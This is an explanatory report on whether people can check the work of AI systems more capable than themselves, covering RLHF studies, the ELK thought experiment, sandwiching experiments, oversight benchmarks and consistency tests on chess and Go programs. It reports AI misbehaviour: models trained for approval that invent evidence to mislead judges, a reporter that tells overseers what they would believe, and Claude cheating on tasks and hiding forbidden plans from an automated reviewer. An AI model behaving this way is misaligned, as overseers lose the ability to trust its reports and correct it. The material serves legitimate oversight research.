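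Algebra gives the bound for the tables, but no theorem gives the chance that a panel of experts will approve a bad research plan. If each expert is right 60 percent of the time and they err independently, a majority of 101 experts will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, 101 experts are no better than one. Establishing that their accuracy is 60 percent rather than 40 also requires either correct answers to compare with, which nobody has for this task, or an assumption that the experts do as well here as on tasks with known answers.

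So people can do without certainty, but they still need grounds for believing that errors are rare.

### When wrong answers convince the judges

The best-known evidence that people approve wrong outputs comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on human ratings. The researchers compared language models before and after this training on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Judges had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests.

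After training, judges approved the models' outputs more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The judges became worse at their job:

| Task and training signal | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
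| Questions, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests as the reward | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than guessing when there are only two answers to choose from. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and stuck to one answer, while the untrained ones sometimes argued for both. The trained models' faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges thought of.

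These figures now look like a poor measure of what ordinary training does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for the question-answering task. During training, the software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to find the answer. The reward model was never given the passage. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer language model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

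They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how much of this effect the experiments measured. The judges in the original study had the passages, and they approved more wrong answers after training.

The faulty set-up resembles the hard case for oversight in one respect. Its reward model couldn't detect what made an answer right, so it rewarded whatever sounded right. But the model it was training usually didn't have the correct answer either. A superhuman system often would, and giving that answer may be the easiest way to sound convincing.

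More recent studies found that people approve wrong outputs even when nobody has trained a model against their judgement. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, report an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. One AI-written assertion was for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. It ignored pairs of equal numbers, which are as close as two numbers can be, and a reader could easily miss this mistake.

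The programmers recognised 74 percent of correct assertions but only 49 percent of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Half of the assertions were correct, so a programmer's approval raised the chance that an assertion was correct from 50 percent to about 59 percent. AI-written explanations did not help overall. Programmers judged less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, and were more confident with poor explanations than with none.

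In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors. They revised their own ratings 21 percent of the time when the AI judge was wrong and 17 percent of the time when it was right, so its mistakes had little effect on how often they made revisions. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbot answers treated density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

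None of these experiments tests the premise directly. The researchers needed to know the correct answers to count the judges' errors, so somebody could check every task. Most of the judges also worked alone and quickly. The results show that human judgments can be unreliable even on fairly easy tasks, but a large team with good tools and several months would surely do better. We can only extrapolate about whether such a team could judge a superhuman system's research plan.

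The best objection is that people can often check what they could not have produced. Proof checkers show this for formal mathematics, and the test for multiplied tables shows it for a long calculation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that verifiers in general may be able to check a claim with a suitable procedure even if they cannot reproduce the computation behind it. It adds that people can still misinterpret truthful evidence because of how it is framed. Someone might confirm that a drug halves the risk of a disease and then overestimate its value because nobody mentioned that the risk was one in a million.

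The objection succeeds for some tasks and fails for others, depending on whether its premise, that no check survives, is true of them. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that checking a paper at the frontier of mathematics may not be much easier than writing it, unless the paper comes with a formal proof. The premise is false for the Jacobian counterexample, which anyone can check with a page of arithmetic, and plausible for a plan to detect deception in systems that don't exist yet.

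### Two worlds with the same evidence

If people can't supply the signal, AI systems might. One system could grade another's work, or people could ask several systems and see whether they agree. But the grades and the level of agreement might look the same whether the answers are right or wrong.

Suppose that people want to know how accurate a system is. In world A its accuracy is a, and in world B it is b. Everything the overseers can observe is the same in both worlds. Whatever procedure they use, it receives the same input in both and returns the same estimate, v. The two errors together cannot be smaller than the distance between the true values:

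|v − a| + |v − b| ≥ |a − b|

At least one of the errors must therefore be |a − b|/2 or more. If the system is right 95 percent of the time in one world and 55 percent in the other, the safest estimate is 75 percent, and it is off by 20 points in both. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does asking more questions if their answers are also the same in both worlds. Randomizing the estimate doesn't help either, since the same reasoning applies to its average error.

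In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves a version of this for calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a system always claims to be 90 percent sure. Its calibration error is zero if it is right 90 percent of the time and 0.3 if it is right 60 percent of the time. Without any correct answers to compare with, an estimate of the error must be off by at least 0.15 in one of these cases. The bound is largest, at 0.5, for a system that always claims certainty and might be always right or always wrong. Wang extends the result to AI judges that see only the questions and the system's outputs.

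The theorem concerns only calibration, so it doesn't rule out learning something about whether a given answer is right. It also bounds only the worst case. Wang found that confidence predicted accuracy in the three language models tested on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Confidence was useful information in those tests, but Wang could tell only because the benchmark has an answer key.

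The proof also assumes that the correct answers can vary while the questions stay fixed. This doesn't hold in arithmetic, where the question determines the answer. An AI judge that knows arithmetic can mark sums without an answer key, and its verdicts will depend on whether the system got them right. An AI judge with knowledge of a research field might be able to do the same there. But people would then have to find out whether the judge has that knowledge, which for a superhuman judge is the original problem again.

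AI judges often make the same mistakes, so disagreement between them is a less reliable warning of error than it would be if their mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared all pairs of 71 models on one benchmark and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

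The same things that mislead people can also mislead AI judges. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined an AI grader that gave too much credit to invalid proofs that used an elaborate framework and technical vocabulary. The grader was built on the model o3, and its error rate was highest on o3's own proofs, at 28.9 percent, compared with 23.3 percent or less on proofs by other models.

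The obvious reply to the two-worlds argument is that the bad world may be very unlikely. The evidence would be the same in both worlds, but that doesn't make them equally probable. Overseers who start out 99 percent confident that they are in the good world will still be 99 percent confident after seeing the evidence, which would be enough for many decisions.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, the 99 percent figure would most naturally come from the system's record on tasks that people can check. Second, searching for the most convincing output can make rare errors common, because it selects for the judge's mistakes, as in the program-search experiment. Suppose that one candidate plan in 1,000 is flawed in a way that makes it look better than any sound plan. Someone who picks a plan at random will rarely get a flawed one. A system that generates 1,000 plans and submits the most convincing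 will submit a flawed one 63 percent of the time, and with 5,000 plans this rises to over 99 percent.

### Two reporters that agree on every checkable case

If a system has answered thousands of checkable questions honestly, that record is evidence, and the simplest expectation is that it will answer the next one honestly too. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a thought experiment to explain why this expectation could be wrong.

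An AI system guards a diamond in a high-tech vault. It can operate many locks, traps and other devices, in sequences too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage they like.

Some plans will look good only because they interfere with the camera. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor has to represent the interference. The predictor therefore contains the information people need, and the task is to extract it.

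The obvious approach is to train another part of the system, which the report calls the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computation. People can label simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and train the reporter to give the right answers. They then hope that it will also answer correctly in complicated cases. But at least two reporters would do perfectly on the simple ones. The "direct translator" works out what the predictor represents as true and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Asked where the diamond is, they would answer as follows:

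| What happens | What people would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it after faking the footage perfectly | In the vault | Stolen | In the vault |

People can correctly label only the first two rows, where the reporters agree. Training reduces the loss, a measure of error on the labelled cases, and both reporters have the same loss. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

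Adding harder cases is of limited help. To create one, a person could secretly operate the vault, try to fool the other viewers, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get some of these cases wrong. But a reporter that imitates the best reasoning any person could do about the footage might get them all right, and it would still miss a trick that relies on physics no person knows.

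Wen and colleagues give a small real example of a detector that worked on one model but not on another. The detector, an existing method that reads a model's internal activity, had spotted faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It was barely better than guessing on faulty programs from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained for approval.

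The thought experiment shows only that labelled cases alone don't determine which reporter training produces. Training might still favour the direct translator for other reasons, such as simplicity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. Developers can adjust training to prefer simpler models. Christiano and colleagues reply that the dictionary may become very large as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, stating which arrangements count as "a diamond in the vault" could take more rules than imitating a person.

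They were more hopeful about penalizing slow computation. A human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for every question, whereas a direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. If the training questions are hard enough, the penalty might favor the direct translator, which answers honestly. The report describes ways this could fail but doesn't rule it out.

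Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which uses the two-worlds argument to compare a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The footage is identical, so a human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds. The predictor's internal computation differs, so a direct translator can give different answers, and developers could reward reporters whose answers respond to what is really happening. The limit on signals computed only from outputs doesn't apply to a method that can read internal computation. However, a reporter whose answers differ between the worlds isn't necessarily honest, because it could be responding to some irrelevant detail.

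Christiano and colleagues count a training method as a failure if they can find one plausible case that defeats it. They chose this standard because they worry that a method that works on human-level systems could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. The standard is very strict for someone deciding whether to use a particular system today, because a method that fails it could still work on most systems people build. But a developer whose method has only succeeded on easy cases doesn't know whether the current system is an easy case.

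### How strongly researchers hold the conclusion

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, accepts much of this argument. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he writes that overseeing a smarter system is hard because "you have no way of obtaining ground truth". He thought people had not really encountered this problem yet, because they could still understand what models were doing by reading their outputs, even if they sometimes wanted help with long ones. A year later, that is less true in mathematics, where an AI system has helped produce a proof of 17 million lines.

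Hubinger doesn't conclude that the problem is impossible. He thinks making AI systems safe could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, but is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as settling P versus NP, a major open problem in computer science. He is hopeful partly because examining a model's internal computation doesn't have to get harder as the model becomes more capable, whereas he expects that judging its behaviour will.

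*Alignment is not solved*, a post on alignment researcher Jan Leike's blog, also treats overseeing models whose actions people no longer understand as an unsolved problem. It reports little progress on hard tasks without clear-cut answers, although his team's scalable oversight research focused on such tasks for much of 2025.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report about the two reporters and heads the Alignment Research Center, is more worried about how soon the problem will arrive. In a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system.

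This judgement concerns control in general, which involves more than checking outputs, and it applies to each approach separately. If three approaches each had a 40 percent chance of working and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one worked. If they could only succeed or fail together, that chance would be 40 percent. Patel adds that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, after which the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves. People would then have to decide whether to trust a safety proposal from a system that knows more about the subject than they do.

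## Testing oversight on tasks where experts know the answer

Nobody can measure how well people would make that decision, because nobody knows which of the system's proposals are right. But researchers can put people in a similar position on an easier task. Participants get questions they cannot answer reliably on their own, along with an AI system that knows more than they do but makes mistakes. Experts then grade the participants' answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed this kind of experiment, called "sandwiching", in 2021. Bowman and colleagues worked out the design in more detail and ran a first, simplified version.

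### How sandwiching works

The name "sandwiching" refers to the model's position between non-experts, who are less capable at the task than it is, and experts, who do better. In Cotra's example, the task is giving medical advice. A language model was trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The aim is to find out whether people with no medical training can get the model to give only sound advice.

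A full experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers choose a task that experts can do and non-experts cannot. The model should have most of the knowledge the task requires but fail to use it reliably.
2. The non-experts use some oversight method to get good work out of the model. They can question it, retrain it or compare its answers, but they cannot ask the experts or read anything the experts have written.
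3. They stop once they are convinced that the model is doing the task well.
4. The experts grade the model's work. Ideally they compare it with the work of a model trained under their own supervision.
5. If the non-experts were wrong to be convinced, the researchers improve the method and start again.

In the third step, the non-experts have to decide whether to trust the model, and nobody can tell them if they are right. Everyone would be in this position with a superhuman system. Bowman and colleagues want to find methods that lead people to the right decision on the first attempt, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

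Sandwiching tests a method that non-experts use to oversee a model, such as ordinary conversation with the model, a debate between two models, or criticism from a second model. A good result supports only the method tested.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest method, in which people chatted with a language model and then chose an answer. They also simplified the design by not letting participants retrain the model and by using an answer key instead of the experts.

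The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. Most MMLU questions come from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and many require specialist knowledge. QuALITY questions are about short stories of around 5,000 words. Most educated adults could answer them after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers allowed only five minutes. The model could see the whole story.

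Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model's help and 100 without it. The researchers then excluded one person from each group who had scored far higher than the others without help (84 percent against 57 on MMLU, and 89 against 49 on QuALITY). These two had also outperformed the model, so they did not fit the role of non-expert. But excluding them makes the method look better, because they had the least to gain from the model's help.

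| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, on average | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model, on average | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The combined vote gave more weight to participants who were more confident. With four options per question, guessing would score 25 percent.

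People and the model did better together than either did alone, so the participants must have caught some of the model's mistakes, and their notes describe how. On MMLU they asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation each time so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY they asked for a quotation from the story and then looked it up. Here again checking is easier than producing, since confirming a quotation is much quicker than finding it.

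The participants were also too sure of their answers. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 of the MMLU questions. If that confidence had been justified, about one of those answers would have been wrong, but about 16 were. On QuALITY, about 11 of 89 such answers were wrong. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they didn't know enough to question it.

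The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could find out which strategies worked, though their accuracy hardly changed as they went on. People overseeing a superhuman system would not get this feedback. The model had also been trained to be helpful, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do against a system that was trying to mislead them. Bowman and colleagues did not think their results justified using the method on more capable models.

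### Fewer tasks with a gap

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86 percent on MMLU, more than the people in the experiment had scored with a model's help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the benchmark to a more modest use in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, checking that small models had not lost general knowledge during safety training.

The same has happened to much harder questions. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, while physicists from neighbouring specialties would take much longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 98 percent of them, for an average of under $3 each. Physicists from neighbouring specialties would make good non-experts for a sandwiching experiment,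 but because Astra already scores 98 percent, even a perfect oversight method could raise accuracy by only two percentage points.

Experts still outperform AI on some tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. But the tasks where experts are still ahead are probably less convenient for experiments, because grading them more often takes a person's time and judgement. Developers can train a model directly on any task that a program can grade, so models are likely to overtake experts on those tasks first.

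Researchers can also create a gap by using a weaker judge, such as a small language model, in place of the non-expert. Small models are cheap to run, so researchers can repeat the same experiment thousands of times.

### Comparing oversight methods

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, used a small model in this way to compare several methods. They also show why counting how often the judge reaches the right answer, as earlier experiments mostly did, can mislead.

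A judge who believes whatever the AI system says can still score well. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school maths problems, it chose the correct one over 90 percent of the time. The trusting judge would be right just as often, and might beat a judge who used a careful method. Yet this judge provides no oversight, and would still believe the system if it began to lie.

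Their alternative measures how much a system gains by telling the truth. The researchers run each question twice. In one run the system argues for the true answer, and the judge then gives that answer a probability, p(true). In the other run the system argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that one a probability, p(false). The agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false)

The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Here is the calculation for three methods, the second of which uses the paper's own numbers:

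| Method | p(true) | p(false) | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge believes everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Method A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Method B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.25 |

Method B leaves the judge less convinced of the true answer than method A does, but it is better for training because a lie earns so much less than the truth. A negative score would mean that lying pays. (In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a variant that works out as twice the difference between the two probabilities. It avoids infinite scores when a judge gives an answer no chance at all, and it ranks these three methods in the same order.)

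One experiment applied the measure to 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the systems had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate scored best. The most surprising result was for "consultancy", in which the judge can question a single system that argues for an assigned answer. Consultancy gave a weaker incentive to be truthful than letting the judge read one argument without asking questions, or even letting the judge decide alone.

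This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, where conversation helped people a lot. The most likely explanation is that the earlier model was trying to help, whereas a system that has to defend a wrong answer can use the judge's questions as further chances to persuade. However, the judge was a small language model, and people might be harder to persuade.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that their systems lied only because the researchers had told them to. The results apply to real deception only if current models can imitate it reasonably well.

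### When no expert can grade the result

The agent score difference can't be used to test oversight on questions whose answers nobody knows. Suppose one system argues for "yes" on such a question and another argues for "no". If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 after the first argument and "no" a probability of 0.6 after the second, the score is 0.29 if the answer is "yes" and −0.29 if it is "no". A positive score would mean the method rewards the truth and a negative score would mean it rewards a lie, but the researchers cannot tell which score is correct. A sandwiching experiment would also fail at its fourth step, because nobody could grade the result.

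Supporters of sandwiching hope to test a method in advance, across many smaller gaps between judges and models, rather than on such questions. If it works when laypeople oversee a model that knows some medicine, and again when doctors oversee a better model, it may also work when the best doctors oversee a model that has overtaken them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues look for such a trend by plotting each method's score against how persuasive the AI systems are. With debate, more persuasive systems had more to gain from telling the truth. Sudhir and colleagues write that this is "not a formal guarantee" for superhuman systems.

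This reply assumes that the next gap will resemble the earlier ones, but it might not. In every test so far, somebody knew what the judges didn't, so the missing knowledge was something a person could learn and a model could probably explain. A superhuman answer might depend on ideas that no one has had, and these may be much harder to explain.

The system might also behave differently on tasks where experts don't know the answer. As in the thought experiment about the two reporters, a system that reports what people would believe looks the same as an honest one wherever experts do know the answer, so both could pass a sandwiching experiment.

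Finally, a method might work well up to some level of AI ability and then fail abruptly. A long record of success is only limited evidence that this won't happen, because the record contains only tasks that some expert could grade, and those are not a random sample of all the tasks the AI might be given.

Researchers learn more when a method fails a sandwiching test than when it passes, because passing cannot certify that the method is good. If non-experts cannot use a method to oversee a model slightly ahead of them, there is little reason to rely on it when the model is far ahead, so a failure can rule the method out.

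### Judging safety proposals

AI safety research is hard to test with sandwiching because it has experts but no answer key. Developers would like AI systems to do much of this research, and someone will have to decide which of the systems' ideas to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make that choice as experienced researchers would.

The study began with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have inspired these, then wrote new proposals to address those questions. One new proposal was to measure whether a model that has worked inside a monitoring system is better at attacking it. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 of the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing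 it with a partner.

At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another researcher had the same preference 53 percent of the time, about what coin flips would produce. Agreement rose to 68 percent for scores that people gave with strong confidence after a discussion.

Baig and colleagues found that in 17 percent of disagreements, one person had misread the proposal, which a discussion can fix. In 23 percent, people had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21 percent, they differed over how important, practical or original the proposal was, or how to weigh these qualities.

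The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with it 77 percent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the rest scored no better than guessing.

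Even the 60 percent score is weak evidence of judgement. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60 percent about 19 times in 20. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach about 60 percent roughly half the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it had longer to reason, which would be a little surprising if it were only guessing.

Some models changed their estimate by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. The models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing.

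Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at predicting which safety proposals experts prefer, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Skill at the tasks in those tests apparently does not carry over to this one.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Other readers suggested letting models debate the proposals, as the researchers had. Changes like these might well raise both scores.

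More time would not solve the deeper problem, which is that the benchmark measures agreement. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two of them will agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 77 percent if q is about 0.87, but also if q is about 0.13, in which case the researchers usually prefer the worse proposal. If they share the same mistaken ideas, they could also agree 77 percent of the time while being right only half the time. Experienced researchers presumably do better than chance, but we can't tell from their agreement rate how much better.

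A low score is therefore hard to interpret once a model's judgments might be better than those of the experts it is compared with. If the researchers were right half the time, a perfect judge would agree with them half the time and get the same score as a model that guesses. For current models, the simpler explanation is that they judge proposals badly, since many give different answers when the proposals are presented in a different order. That explanation will be less convincing for a model without such faults that still disagrees with the experts.

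### Safety problems that come with a score

AI systems do far better at safety research when a test can measure the result. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattering users (sycophancy) and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and checked the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks.

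The score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed. If a model behaves well in 60 percent of test cases and training raises this to 90 percent, the method closed 30 of the remaining 40 points, or 75 percent. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, the best methods closed anywhere from 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that Claude had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment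 failures* reports 85 percent for Claude and 20 percent for people on deception.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, because people submitted an idea and never saw how it did, while Claude's result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But regardless of who has the better ideas, being able to try 150 of them in two days is a real advantage for a developer with a reliable benchmark.

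The researchers caught Claude breaking the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, Claude resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to hide from the automated reviewer that its plan was forbidden. The researchers could recognise this as cheating because they had set clear rules and could read the code.

The tests also missed losses in the model's general abilities. A method was supposed to leave these abilities intact, but the check was too coarse to catch a drop of around ten points. According to Chen and colleagues, instruction-following ability fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

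One of their experiments comes closer to the situation people may face with superhuman systems, because the overseer was weaker than the model it was overseeing. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early Opus version scored 65 percent on a set of automated safety audits, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training. Sonnet 5 didn't have to be able to judge everything Opus 4.8 did, because the audits provided the feedback. The process would not have corrected any fault the audits missed.

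Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. Claude would have no score to improve if there were no benchmark for a fault. The title of the later version limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using AI systems first for experimental safety work, especially for testing and improving ways to evaluate research. Better evaluation methods could then help people judge work that has no score. The essay adds that this plan becomes harder if the AI systems might be scheming, meaning that they only pretend to cooperate. Even with honest systems, people could test the new evaluation methods only on questions whose answers somebody already knows.

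## Testing answers for logical consistency

People can test some answers without knowing the right ones. Suppose a system gives a 30 percent chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre by 2100, and a 20 percent chance that it will rise by more than half a metre. Nobody can check either forecast against the outcome today. However, any rise of more than a metre is also a rise of more than half a metre, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Since it is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

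This is a consistency check. Fluri and colleagues define it in general terms. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions and y₁, …, yₙ their correct answers, which may be unknown. A consistency rule has the form

if P(x₁, …, xₙ), then Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

People can confirm that a relation P holds between the questions, such as "x₁ is a special case of x₂". Q is a relation that the correct answers must then satisfy, in this example y₁ ≤ y₂. If a system's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the violation doesn't show which, and all of them may be wrong.

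People still have to confirm that the inputs are related in the way the consistency check assumes. This is easy when two chess positions are mirror images, but two wordings of a question can differ in meaning in ways that are easy to miss. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand and acknowledge that they may have missed some that changed the meaning.

Consistency tests compare a system's answers with each other, so they don't need the ground truth that accuracy tests require. They also differ from repeated sampling, which means asking the same question several times to see whether the answer changes. A system can give the same answer every time and still contradict it on a related question. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast share prices. It gave the same answer on all five attempts 95 percent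 of the time, but its forecasts for related events were often inconsistent with each other.

### Contradictions in a superhuman chess program

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. Leela evaluates a position on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). They used four rules, all simple enough for an amateur to apply:

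- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation, apart from the switch to the other player's point of view.
- **Recommended moves.** The evaluation should also stay about the same after the move that Leela considers best.
- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black swap positions, the evaluation should swap with them.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter in chess, so rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.

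They tested the first three rules on 400,000 positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so they randomly generated 200,000 to test board transformations. Leela searched 400 continuations per position, enough for superhuman play. The table gives the share of positions where two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount. A difference of 0.5 separates a certain draw from an even chance of a draw or a win.

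| Rule | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were glaring. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate.

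When Leela searched eight times as many continuations, it violated the recommended-move rule 3 to 6.6 times less often, depending on the threshold.

A targeted search found contradictions more often than random sampling did. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random positions, keeps those with the largest contradictions, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. Against a version of Leela that searched 1,600 continuations, 0.09 percent of the positions the algorithm tried had a difference above 0.75, compared with 0.01 percent of random positions. A low rate of contradictions in a random sample is therefore weak evidence of what a targeted search would find.

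Playing strength did not reliably predict consistency. The researchers also tested two versions of another program, Stockfish, and adjusted the amount of search until both played about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network broke the recommended-move rule by more than 0.5 in 1.1 percent of positions. The version with hand-written evaluation rules did so in 0.2 percent, probably because it needed about 50 times as much search to play equally well.

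### Rare errors that an opponent can find

Some Go programs have a weakness close to that of Burden's imagined chess computer, which beats a world champion but loses to an amateur. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. This trick worked even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

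KataGo's developers then trained it on games of this kind. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the attack still won 65 percent of games against the retrained program. After more training, another version of the attack won 56 percent, even though KataGo was searching 65,536 positions per move. People can easily find the right moves in the positions where KataGo goes wrong.

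An average over ordinary games hides such errors because they seldom come up. If a program badly misjudges one position in 5,000 and makes 40 moves in a game, it has about a 0.8 percent chance of meeting such a position by accident. But an opponent who knows how to set one up can do so in every game.

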